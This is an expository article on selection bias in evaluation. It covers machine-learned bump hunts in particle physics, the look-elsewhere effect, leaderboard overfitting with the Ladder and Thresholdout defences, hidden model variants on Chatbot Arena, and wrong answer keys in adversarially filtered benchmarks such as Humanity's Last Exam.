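Expressions built from addition, subtraction and multiplication are polynomials. For a single polynomial, h is the number of coefficients that can vary independently, and this number grows slowly with program length. For example, the full polynomial of degree two in each of two variables has nine such coefficients but takes 53 nodes to write as a tree. Cranmer and Bowman found no h above 100 in their tests with seven variables. With h = 100, 100,000 training events and η = 5%, the true error exceeds the measured error by at most about 9 percentage points.

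This supports limiting program size, but the bound is too loose to replace a holdout. In Cranmer and Bowman's Higgs example, the filter kept only about 5% of the background, so an uncertainty of 9 percentage points is larger than the background rate. The calculation also doesn't cover the FOCUS programs, which could contain sines, because a sine wave of freely adjustable frequency can reproduce any labelling of any number of suitably placed events.

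Cranmer and Bowman also found a winning program whose score was inflated by chance. Its score on a sample of 400 events was about three standard deviations above its average on other such samples, which would happen to a randomly chosen program about once in a thousand times. They recommend training samples large enough that noise in the score is no bigger than the smallest improvement worth having, and a large test sample for picking the winner. Using a large test sample reduces the selection bias but does not remove it, because the winner is then chosen by its score on that sample.

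### Learning from the signal region itself

The FOCUS team knew the mass of the D⁺ and could use a common decay as a proxy for the rare one. Physicists looking for an unknown particle have neither a known mass nor a proxy decay, so in *Anomaly Detection for Resonant New Physics with Machine Learning*, Collins, Howe and Nachman (2018) proposed training a filter on the events in the signal region.

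Their method is a form of weak supervision, which means that nobody labels individual events as signal or background. For each possible mass of the new particle, they take the events in a window around that mass and the events in the sidebands next to it. A neural network learns to tell the two groups apart from features that do not depend on the mass, such as the number of tracks in a jet (a spray of particles). Suppose that a fraction f of the events in the window are signal, and that the sidebands contain only background. For an event with features x,

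frequency in window / frequency in sidebands = f × p_signal(x)/p_background(x) + (1 − f).

The left side increases with p_signal/p_background, so a perfect classifier that separates the window from the sidebands would rank events in the same order as a perfect classifier that separates signal from background.

If there is no signal, the groups differ only by chance, and the network learns those chance differences. For example, if the window happens to contain slightly too many events with narrow jets, the network will treat narrow jets as a sign of signal. The filter will then keep more events in the window than in the sidebands, creating a peak even though there is no particle.

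Masking the window would leave the network nothing to learn from. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) points out that the exact filter is not known before unblinding, so a team has to test the whole procedure that produces it. A filter that learns only what ordinary events look like, and flags unusual ones, can still be frozen in advance, but which events count as unusual depends on how physicists choose to represent the data.

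Collins and colleagues prevent the false peak by never letting a network select the events it was trained on. Collins, Howe and Nachman (2019), in *Extending the Bump Hunt with Machine Learning*, give the full procedure for one mass window, a nested cross-validation like the one for choosing genes:

1. Divide the events at random into five parts (folds) with the same distribution of masses, and set one fold aside.
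2. Train twenty networks on three of the other folds, each from a different random start, and keep the one that does best on the fourth. Rotate the four folds and average the four winning networks.
3. Apply the averaged network to the fold that was set aside, and keep a fixed share of the most signal-like events, such as the top 0.2%.
4. Repeat with each of the other folds set aside, merge the selected events, and fit a smooth curve to their masses outside the window. An excess over this curve inside the window is a possible signal.

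A network may still learn to prefer narrow jets because of a fluctuation in its training folds. But the held-out fold contains different collisions, in which narrow jets are on average no more common in the window than in the sidebands. The filter's selection is then useless, but it doesn't create a peak. A real particle would leave the same pattern in every fold.

Collins and colleagues tested this on simulated pairs of jets, with 522 signal events among 81,341 background events in the window. The filter raised the excess from 1.8 to 7 standard deviations. When they left out the signal, no significant peak appeared. ATLAS, one of the two large general-purpose experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, applied the approach to real pairs of jets in 2020. ATLAS and its counterpart CMS have since used several variants, but none of these searches has found a new particle.

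### The look-elsewhere effect

Repeating the procedure for many mass windows makes false alarms more likely, which physicists call the look-elsewhere effect. If there is only background, the local P-value is the chance of a peak at least as strong as the observed one at a particular mass, and the global P-value is the chance of such a peak anywhere in the range searched.

For a bump of known shape there is a shortcut, due to Eilam Gross and Ofer Vitells. Let q be the squared significance of a bump at a given mass. Simulate background-only data, scan the masses, and count how often q rises through some low level c₀. If this happens N₀ times per scan on average, then for a much higher level c,

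global P ≈ local P + N₀ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2).

If q rises through c₀ = 1 four times per scan, a peak of five standard deviations (c = 25) has a global P-value of about 4 × e^(−12), or 0.000025. This is equivalent to about four standard deviations at a mass fixed in advance. The shortcut needs few simulations because q often crosses such a low threshold.

Collins and colleagues (2018) wrote that training across folds adds no correction beyond the one for the mass scan. They had noticed that selections in different folds might be correlated, but saw no distortion in their tests. *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (Hein, Nachman and Shih, 2025) shows that these correlations can distort the results. If the window happens to contain a large excess of events with narrow jets, a random division will probably put part of that excess in several folds. Each network then learns from its training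 folds to select events with narrow jets, and the fold set aside also contains too many of them.

Each fold gives the right result on average over many repetitions of the experiment. But the folds' counts tend to be high together, so the merged count varies more than the P-value calculation assumes, and very small P-values occur too often. Hein and colleagues found that the distortion grew when they used five and ten folds instead of two, which they attribute to the growing overlap between training sets. The ATLAS search of 2020 and later searches merged their counts in this way, though those teams also ran their own calibration studies.

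Training on one half of the data and selecting events from the other half gave correct P-values but was the least sensitive method, because the network had less data to learn from. In a simple test, early stopping, which ends training when results on validation events no longer improve, corrected the P-values for neural networks trained across folds. It did not help with boosted decision trees. It also made the networks less sensitive, because they sometimes detected a real signal only after about 40 passes through the data, when training would already have stopped. Hein and colleagues conclude that folds offer a good compromise if physicists correct the remaining distortion.

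The most direct correction is to run the whole procedure, including training, on many background-only datasets and see how often it produces a peak as strong as the real one. As with Holländer and colleagues' shuffled tumour data, this accounts for the network's flexibility without requiring a count of trials. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, estimate that establishing a significance of five standard deviations takes about 10 million such datasets. The 2019 procedure trains 400 networks per window, and its example uses nine windows, so a full calibration would require training 36 billion networks. The Gross–Vitells shortcut generally doesn't work, because a trained network's results don't follow the distribution that the shortcut assumes.

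Physicists could instead account for the search in advance with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number calculated from the data whose expected value is at most 1 when there is no signal. Without a signal, the probability that it reaches 1,000 is therefore at most one in a thousand. A team can calculate an e-value for each possible mass and average them with weights chosen beforehand. The average is also an e-value and needs no further correction, but spreading the weight over more masses reduces how much a signal at any one mass adds to it. Grosso and colleagues see no clear way to build powerful e-values for searches that leave the signal unspecified, which are the ones that need the networks.

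The scope of "elsewhere" is also unclear. A student may count only the masses in one plot, while the head of the experiment could count every analysis the collaboration runs. One search at Fermilab's Tevatron collider scanned 5,036 mass distributions, and its team calibrated the result by simulating all of them together. By convention, physicists correct only for the range of their own analysis and rely on the strict five-standard-deviation threshold to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues think this is less safe for a network used to look for anything unusual, because it may search as large a space as a whole programme of ordinary analyses. They ask authors to state their definition of "elsewhere".

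### Testing the procedure before unblinding

Because full calibration is so demanding, physicists check the procedure on smaller datasets that should contain no signal. They can use simulated collisions, but simulations describe jets imperfectly. Recent CMS and ATLAS searches also used real collisions in which the two jets were far apart in angle, because the particles they were looking for should be rare in those collisions.

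As a third check, ATLAS trained a generative model, which produces artificial events, on a small random fraction of the signal region. Any real signal in so small a sample should be too weak for the model to learn. The team could then generate as many background-only datasets as it needed, and these revealed a significant bias at low masses that the other checks had not fully shown. Amram and colleagues note as a weakness that a search that itself uses a generative model may describe artificial events more easily than real ones.

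A team also has to show that its procedure can find a signal. CMS added about 20 kinds of simulated signal and found that the learned filters increased the significance by up to a factor of six. For several signals, none of the filters did better than a search without one. A team can also overfit to these test signals, which are evaluation criteria too, by adjusting the method until it finds them. Amram and colleagues suggest a final test on signals that outsiders choose and hide from the team until the method is frozen.

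If a search finds an excess, physicists will want to design a filter specifically for it. Applying that filter to the same data would not give a valid P-value, because the excess in those data was the reason for building it. Amram and colleagues therefore recommend setting aside 20% to 50% of a fixed dataset to test the targeted filter. The lower figure is based on the assumption that a targeted search is at least twice as sensitive as a general one. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so a targeted search on 20% of the data would then be at least as sensitive as a general search on the other 80%. Experiments that are still running can test the excess on new collisions instead.

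## Public leaderboards and test sets that are used again and again

Machine-learning researchers usually have to judge each new model on the same test set as the last one, unlike physicists whose experiment is still running and can supply new data. In a typical Kaggle contest, the organisers publish the test questions but keep the answers secret. Contestants submit predicted answers, the organisers score them, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The contestants then adjust their models and submit new predictions.

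Only a contestant's first score is sure to be a proper holdout result. After that, contestants keep the changes that raised their score, which makes the test set part of their search. The textbook remedy is to use fresh data for every question that depends on earlier answers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a researcher who asks m such questions can use only about 1/m of the data for each. Kaggle uses a version of this remedy that needs less data. It scores the public leaderboard on one part of the test set and bases the final ranking on another part, which it uses only once.

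### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how high someone can climb without learning anything. Suppose each of the n hidden answers is 0 or 1. The attacker does the following:

1. Submit k files of random answers.
2. Keep the files that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept files, and submit the result.

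With n = 4,000 and k = 1,000, a random file scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points. About 500 files pass step 2, and their average score is 50.6%, so each has a 50.6% chance of being right on any one question. When these files vote, their small advantages add up while their errors mostly cancel, and the majority is right on about 61% of the questions.

In general, each kept file has an advantage of about 0.4/√n, and a majority vote's advantage grows with the square root of the number of voters. The public score therefore rises by about 0.23 × √(k/n), as long as k is well below n. The table compares this gain with that from keeping the best random file.

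| Random files submitted (n = 4,000) | Average score of the best file | Score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.5% |
| 400 | 52.3% | 57.1% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

The attacker adapts only once, in step 3, but this changes how the bias grows with k. Picking the best of k fixed files gives a bias proportional to √(ln k). In the attack, the final file depends on which of the k files passed, so it could have been any of about 2^k files. Substituting N = 2^k into σ√(2 ln N) gives an upper bound on the bias that grows in proportion to √k.

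Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels. The public score was based on 4,000 of them, and the attacker did not need to know which ones. On the other 8,000, the final submission was right about half the time. Kaggle limited how often contestants could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places, but rounding does not stop the attack if it is finer than 1/√n, where n is the number of labels behind the public score (1.6 percentage points in this contest).

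### The Ladder: publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's defence withholds most of the scores. The organisers choose a margin η, such as one percentage point, and apply these rules to each contestant:

1. Start with a best error of infinity, where the error is the share of wrong answers.
2. Calculate the error of each new submission on the hidden answers.
3. If it is below the current best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it, and make it the new best.
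4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Once an attacker has a score of 50%, a random file that scores 50.6% gets the same reply as one that scores 49.4%, so they cannot tell which to keep. The published error can fall at most about 1/η times, where η is the required margin of improvement. With a margin of one point, a contestant receives at most about 100 informative replies, however many files they send.

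To measure accuracy, Blum and Hardt take the lowest true error among the files submitted so far and compare it with the published best. The leaderboard error is the largest gap between the two at any point in the contest. They prove that, for a suitable η, this gap is very likely to be at most a constant times

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3),

no matter how contestants use the replies. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, thousands of extra submissions do little harm. They also prove that no method can guarantee a gap smaller than the order of √(ln k/n), even if contestants choose all their files in advance.

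The Ladder's error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test items, so a tight guarantee requires a very large test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that a leaderboard error of 0.01 requires a million test items, and suggests that contestants might gain more from having those items as training data. The Ladder also fails if one person can open a new account for every submission, because each account's first submission gets a score.

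Organisers may not know which margin to choose, so Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin automatically. It compares each new submission with the best so far, item by item, and publishes the new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference. This is a lenient test, roughly at the 15% significance level, and they describe its use as mainly heuristic. In their simulated contest, it limited the attack's bias to about what the best of k random files would gain by luck, even though they had adapted the attack to it by voting only among files that improved the published score. Few files did, because each improvement makes the next one less likely.

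Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later designed a "shifted" majority attack to get past the point where the Ladder stops giving feedback. As a defence, Hardt added random noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n, where n is the number of test items, and this mostly neutralised the majority attack. With 4,000 test items, the standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points, which is larger than the lead of most contest winners.

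### Thresholdout: a holdout with a budget

The Ladder tracks only the best score. Researchers often want to use a holdout for other purposes, such as checking whether a particular variable is related to the outcome. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this. The analyst can use the training set freely but can access the holdout only through the algorithm.

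A query is any rule that gives each record a value between 0 and 1. For example, it may give 1 if a classifier is right about the record and 0 if it is wrong, in which case the average is the classifier's accuracy. The holdout's owner chooses a threshold T, a noise level and a budget B. Thresholdout then works as follows:

1. Add random noise to T.
2. For each query, calculate its average on the training set and on the holdout, and add fresh noise to the threshold before comparing them.
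3. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold, answer with the training average.
4. Otherwise, answer with the holdout average plus noise, subtract one from the budget, and draw new noise for T.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

If a result holds up, the analyst receives a number they could have calculated themselves and learns only that it is about right. They learn more from the holdout only when the two sets disagree, and each disagreement uses up part of the budget.

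Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 variables of pure noise. Their simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign. The analyst then built a classifier from the 500 variables with the strongest correlations in the training set. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The mistake resembles choosing genes before cross-validation, except that this analyst appeared to check each variable on held-out data. With Thresholdout, the classifier did not overfit the holdout. When 20 of the variables were weakly correlated with the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier using Thresholdout.

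### Why privacy prevents overfitting

The noise makes Thresholdout differentially private, a property that computer scientists developed to protect people's records. A randomised procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs O,

P[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[A(S′) ∈ O].

With ε = 0.1, replacing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%.

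A classifier overfits a holdout when it depends on peculiarities of the records in it. An analyst who sees only differentially private answers about the holdout learns very little about those peculiarities. Anything the analyst calculates from those answers is also differentially private, so there is no need to count the analyses the analyst might have chosen had the data been different, which Gelman and Loken call forking paths. But the privacy loss adds up over successive answers, so Thresholdout needs a budget.

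Dwork and colleagues show that a reused holdout set loses little of its protection against overfitting if the answers it gives are differentially private. The probability that a query's average on n holdout records is wrong by τ or more is at most 2e^(−2τ²n) if the query was fixed in advance, and at most 6e^(−τ²n) if the analyst chose it after seeing τ-differentially private answers.

For the whole algorithm, say that a query has overfitted if its training average is more than τ/2 from the true value. With m queries and suitable settings,

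P[an answer is wrong by τ or more before B queries have overfitted] ≤ β.

In words, every answer is very likely to be accurate until the analyst has overfitted the training set B times. The required number of holdout records is of the order of

(ln(m/β)/τ²) × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The first factor is roughly what m queries fixed in advance would need, and the second accounts for adapting the queries to earlier answers. An analyst can therefore ask a huge number of questions if few of them overfit. Some limit of this kind is unavoidable because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² queries from an analyst who adapts each one to cause errors.

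The proof's constants are large. With 1,000 queries, a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of 10, it requires about 69 million holdout records, compared with about 2,100 if the analyst fixed the same queries in advance. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and their experiment used much less noise. They set T at 0.04, so the reported accuracy could be wrong by up to four points whenever Thresholdout answered from the training set. This is precise enough to expose a false accuracy of 63%, but not to rank contestants who are half a point apart.

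### What retests found

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues considered Kaggle contests clear evidence that reuse causes overfitting, because public scores were often better than final ones. But the one contest that Blum and Hardt examined showed little overfitting. In it, 200 teams tried to predict the quality of photos. The public leaderboard used 3,600 labels and the final ranking used 8,400. The organisers processed 1,785 submissions. The leading submissions did slightly worse on the public labels than on the final ones, which is the opposite of overfitting, but the difference could have been due to chance. On a yes-or-no task of the same size, the random-answer attack would have reached about 65% accuracy with that many submissions.

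Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred Kaggle contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They compared the public scores, which contestants had consulted repeatedly, with the scores on the part of the test set that Kaggle used once. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of small image, and ImageNet, which has a thousand kinds. Researchers had reused both collections for years. The team followed the original collection methods as closely as it could. Classifiers were still less accurate on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points for ImageNet.

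Models kept nearly the same order on the new test sets, and a gain of one point on the old test set came with a gain of more than one point on the new one. If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, as theorists had feared, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, since they came after the most reuse. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the ImageNet drop to the way Recht's team chose the images. The team showed each candidate image to several workers, recorded the share who agreed that it matched its label, and selected new images whose shares matched those of the old ones. A share based on a few workers is a noisy estimate of the true share among all workers. Suppose that 90% of all workers would accept a clear image and 50% would accept an ambiguous one, and that 80% of the images in the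 old pool are clear but only 40% of those in the new pool. If seven out of ten workers accept an image, the probability that it is clear is 66% if it comes from the old pool and 25% if it comes from the new one. New images therefore have a lower true share, on average, than old images with the same measured share, and are harder to classify.

This is also selection bias, but in the choice of test images. A filter with a threshold on a noisy measurement lets in some images only because of measurement error, and it lets in more of them when the pool is worse. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) estimates that correcting for this bias reduces the unexplained drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. Overfitting may explain some of the remaining drop, but so may any other difference between the two sets of images.

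Blum and Hardt suggest one reason why so much reuse did so little harm. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model is well ahead of the old one are in effect following the Ladder's rules. Competing models also tend to fail on the same items, which limits the effect of luck, as it did in Zhang and Zhao's audit. Finally, contestants were trying to build good models, so they had little reason to submit random answers. None of this protects a test set from a search that maximises the score by any available means.

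### Luck at the top of current leaderboards

Even if nobody adapts to a test set, the model in first place has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks. The paper's snapshot of the leaderboard had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%.

Resampling gives an estimate of how much luck raised the leaders' score. Each round draws 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, ranks all the entries on that draw, and records how far the winner's score exceeds its score on the full test. The excess is averaged over 5,000 rounds and scaled down to the noise level of 500 tasks. By this estimate, the leaders' score was about 0.9 points too high. The formula σ√(2 ln N) gives a larger estimate, 5.8 points, because it doesn't account for most entries being too weak to win by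 luck and many failing on the same tasks.

A bias of 0.9 points is small relative to a score of 79.2%, but it is larger than seven of the 13 gains in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated bias of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of the tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It accounts only for luck among the models on the leaderboard, not for versions that a company tried but never made public.

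### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, seems well protected against reuse because its questions keep changing. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The operators calculate scores from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins, its losses and its opponents' strength. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points to about 51%.

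Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that companies could test many versions of a model anonymously on a public leaderboard and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

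The team also submitted its own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper is less clear about how much a company gains from submitting many variants. Its summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants in a simulation, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20.

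LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of spread for the variants' scores, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. They also said that the identical copies' scores agreed within their margins of error, that any company could test variants, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

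A rough calculation supports the operators' figure for luck alone. After v votes against similar opponents, a score has a standard deviation of about 350/√v points, or 6 points at 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points. At 1,000 votes, the best of 27 would gain about 22. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), Messing simulated the best of 27 by resampling 4,676 Arena matches and got gains of 32 to 56 points, depending on how the evaluation was set up. The effect on the live leaderboard should be smaller, because the median model there has 3,464 votes at launch. The overlapping margins of error do not count against Singh and colleagues, because publishing the higher of two scores that differ only by chance is selection bias.

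Fresh votes can remove this luck, but they come from the same kind of people, so they cannot correct for a company fitting its model to the tastes of Arena's users. The operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When Singh and colleagues trained models on a mix containing 70% Arena data, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that imitates the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to real votes.

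Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated April 2026), still lets companies test several variants privately and withdraw them. If a company releases a model after an anonymous test, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. The fresh votes work like a holdout if Arena calculates the final score from them alone. If the old votes still count, the fresh ones only dilute the effect of luck. For example, a lucky 14-point bonus from 3,000 private votes would still be about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes.

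Outsiders cannot correct a score for hidden model variants because they don't know how many there were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) ask how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. The answer depends on how similar the variants are, since near-identical models offer few extra chances of a lucky high score. In their examples, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

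They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. In 391 of 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers, the lead was too small to be significant even if nobody had hidden any variants. The top model on the older version of the leaderboard led by 2.6 standard errors. Under two of their assumptions about similarity, that lead would remain significant with 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27.

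The calculation assumes that the provider settled on its variants before seeing any benchmark scores. A provider who uses each score to design the next variant is reusing the test adaptively, and Yang and Chen's guarantee doesn't cover that. They therefore want leaderboard operators either to ask for the number of variants and a record of how the provider settled on them, or to confirm the winner on independent data.

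## Benchmarks made of the questions that models fail

Leaderboard contestants search for a better model on a fixed set of questions, but some benchmark builders search for the questions. They run current models on a large pool of candidates and keep the questions that the models get wrong. This makes the benchmark hard, but it can also keep questions where a model's answer was marked wrong only because the key (the official answer) is wrong.

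### From giveaways to difficulty

Researchers first used this method, called adversarial filtering, to remove giveaways. If the wrong options in a multiple-choice test tend to be shorter than the right ones, for example, a model can score well without understanding the questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to SWAG (2018), a test of common sense, and its successor HellaSwag (2019). For both tests, one model wrote wrong options and another filtered out the easy questions. HellaSwag used stronger models as filters.

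*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper version called AFLite, which doesn't need a surplus of machine-written options or a newly trained language model in every round. It works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the dataset, discard that part, and use the model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
2. Divide the questions at random, train a simple classifier on one portion, and have it predict the answers to the rest. Do this for many random divisions.
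3. For each question, calculate how often the classifiers that had not trained on it were right. Remove the questions with the highest rates, provided they exceed a threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until few questions exceed the threshold.

*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) used 20 simple classifiers and removed questions that they got right more than 80% of the time, because a question that a simple classifier can answer probably contains a giveaway. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reports that AFLite can remove giveaways that nobody had identified. A correct answer no longer suggests a giveaway when the filter is a leading language model, which may be right because it knows the subject. Filtering with such a model selects for difficult questions, and for anything else that makes a good model disagree with the answer key.

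### Why wrong keys pass the filter

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. The screening models' answers match 80% of the right keys and 2% of the wrong ones. The filter removes every question where they match, which is 760 questions with right keys and one with a wrong key. Of the 239 questions that remain, 49 (about 20%) have a wrong key.

In general, if w is the share of wrong keys among the submissions, and the models match a fraction a of the right keys and b of the wrong ones, the share after filtering is

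w(1 − b) / [w(1 − b) + (1 − w)(1 − a)].

Better screening models make the problem worse, because they remove more of the sound questions and hardly any of the faulty ones:

| Right keys that the models match | Wrong keys after filtering (w = 5%, b = 2%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

This is selection on a noisy measurement, like the agreement threshold that let ambiguous images into the new ImageNet test set. Phang and colleagues found signs of it when they applied AFLite to two datasets in which five people had labelled each test item. The stronger the model used in the filter, the less those people had agreed about the items it kept. Agreement was consistently high for the items removed in the first round. But people also disagree about items that are difficult or ambiguous, so low agreement doesn't show that a label is wrong.

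### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

The best-known benchmark of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author of the paper.

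Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. If the question had a short exact answer, every model had to fail. Phan and colleagues give two versions of the rule for multiple-choice questions. In one, all models but one had to fail. In the other, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. If a model chose the right answer for bad reasons, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding options. Contributors could therefore adapt their questions to these particular models.

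The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees graded the questions and suggested improvements, but did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that 6,000 candidates remained after this review. The organisers and trained reviewers made the final selection.

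The filter passed 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, so it could have multiplied the share of wrong answer keys by up to 1/0.19, or about 5. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and nearly all of those passed, the share would have risen to about 16% before human review. These estimates are rough because the 70,000 attempts may include several versions of the same question.

The first public release of Humanity's Last Exam had 3,000 questions. The organisers paid people to report errors until March 2025, removed the confirmed ones, and settled on 2,500 questions in April. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, they also removed questions that were easy to look up. They flagged questions that a model answered correctly only with a search tool, then checked each by hand. This step was unlikely to remove questions with wrong answer keys, because it flagged a question only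 if a model's answer matched the key.

### What the audits found

In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit used independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

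The organisers had already asked experts at US research universities to check 200 questions, let the question writers reply, and removed or revised questions with similar faults. A second check, on another 200 questions, gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4%, though with a sample of that size the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%. After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers commissioned a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

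Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many experts have to object. Phan and colleagues defend the stricter standard with cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. They add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outsiders can't easily look up, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are reasonable explanations for disagreement, but they fit poorly with the organisers' promise that every answer is unambiguous and easy to verify. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting.

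In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Where a fault seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, models could suggest others, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, often because the team lacked the specialist knowledge to settle them.

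The number of revised questions overstates the effect on scores, because in some of them only the explanation was faulty. On the text-only questions, the seven models in the results table gained between 7.8 and 11.5 percentage points after the corrections. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33% to 43% overall, and from 14% to 52% on items where the team had changed the question or the answer. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up about 26% of the total, which is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology.

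All seven models also scored higher on the repaired questions than on the corrected exam as a whole. That fits the wrong-key calculation, since many of these questions would have passed the original filter because they were faulty, not because they were hard. However, the experts could see the models' answers while deciding on corrections. Zhai and colleagues treated those answers only as clues, but in doubtful cases the experts may have been swayed towards answers that models tend to give, which would also raise the scores.

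The original exam is losing its role as a measure of the best models. The top score had reached 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the exam as a legacy test, and the company's current index uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond.

### An unfair test for the screening models

The filter also distorts comparisons between models, even if the answer key has no errors. Suppose models A and B each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, including 300 that both get right. If a benchmark builder keeps only the 600 questions that A fails, A scores zero and B scores 100 out of 600, or 17%. Keeping only the questions that B fails would reverse the result, although the two models did equally well on the full set.

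Phang and colleagues tested this with 18 language models and four datasets. They filtered each dataset with AFLite, using each model in turn, then ranked all the models on what remained. When the filter used a model's own pretrained network, that model usually fell several places and never rose. The ranked networks had been trained for the task separately from those in the filter, so shared pretraining was enough to put a model at a disadvantage.

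Strong filters also made the rest of the ranking unstable. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45% on a task where guessing gives 33%. With the scores so close together, a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

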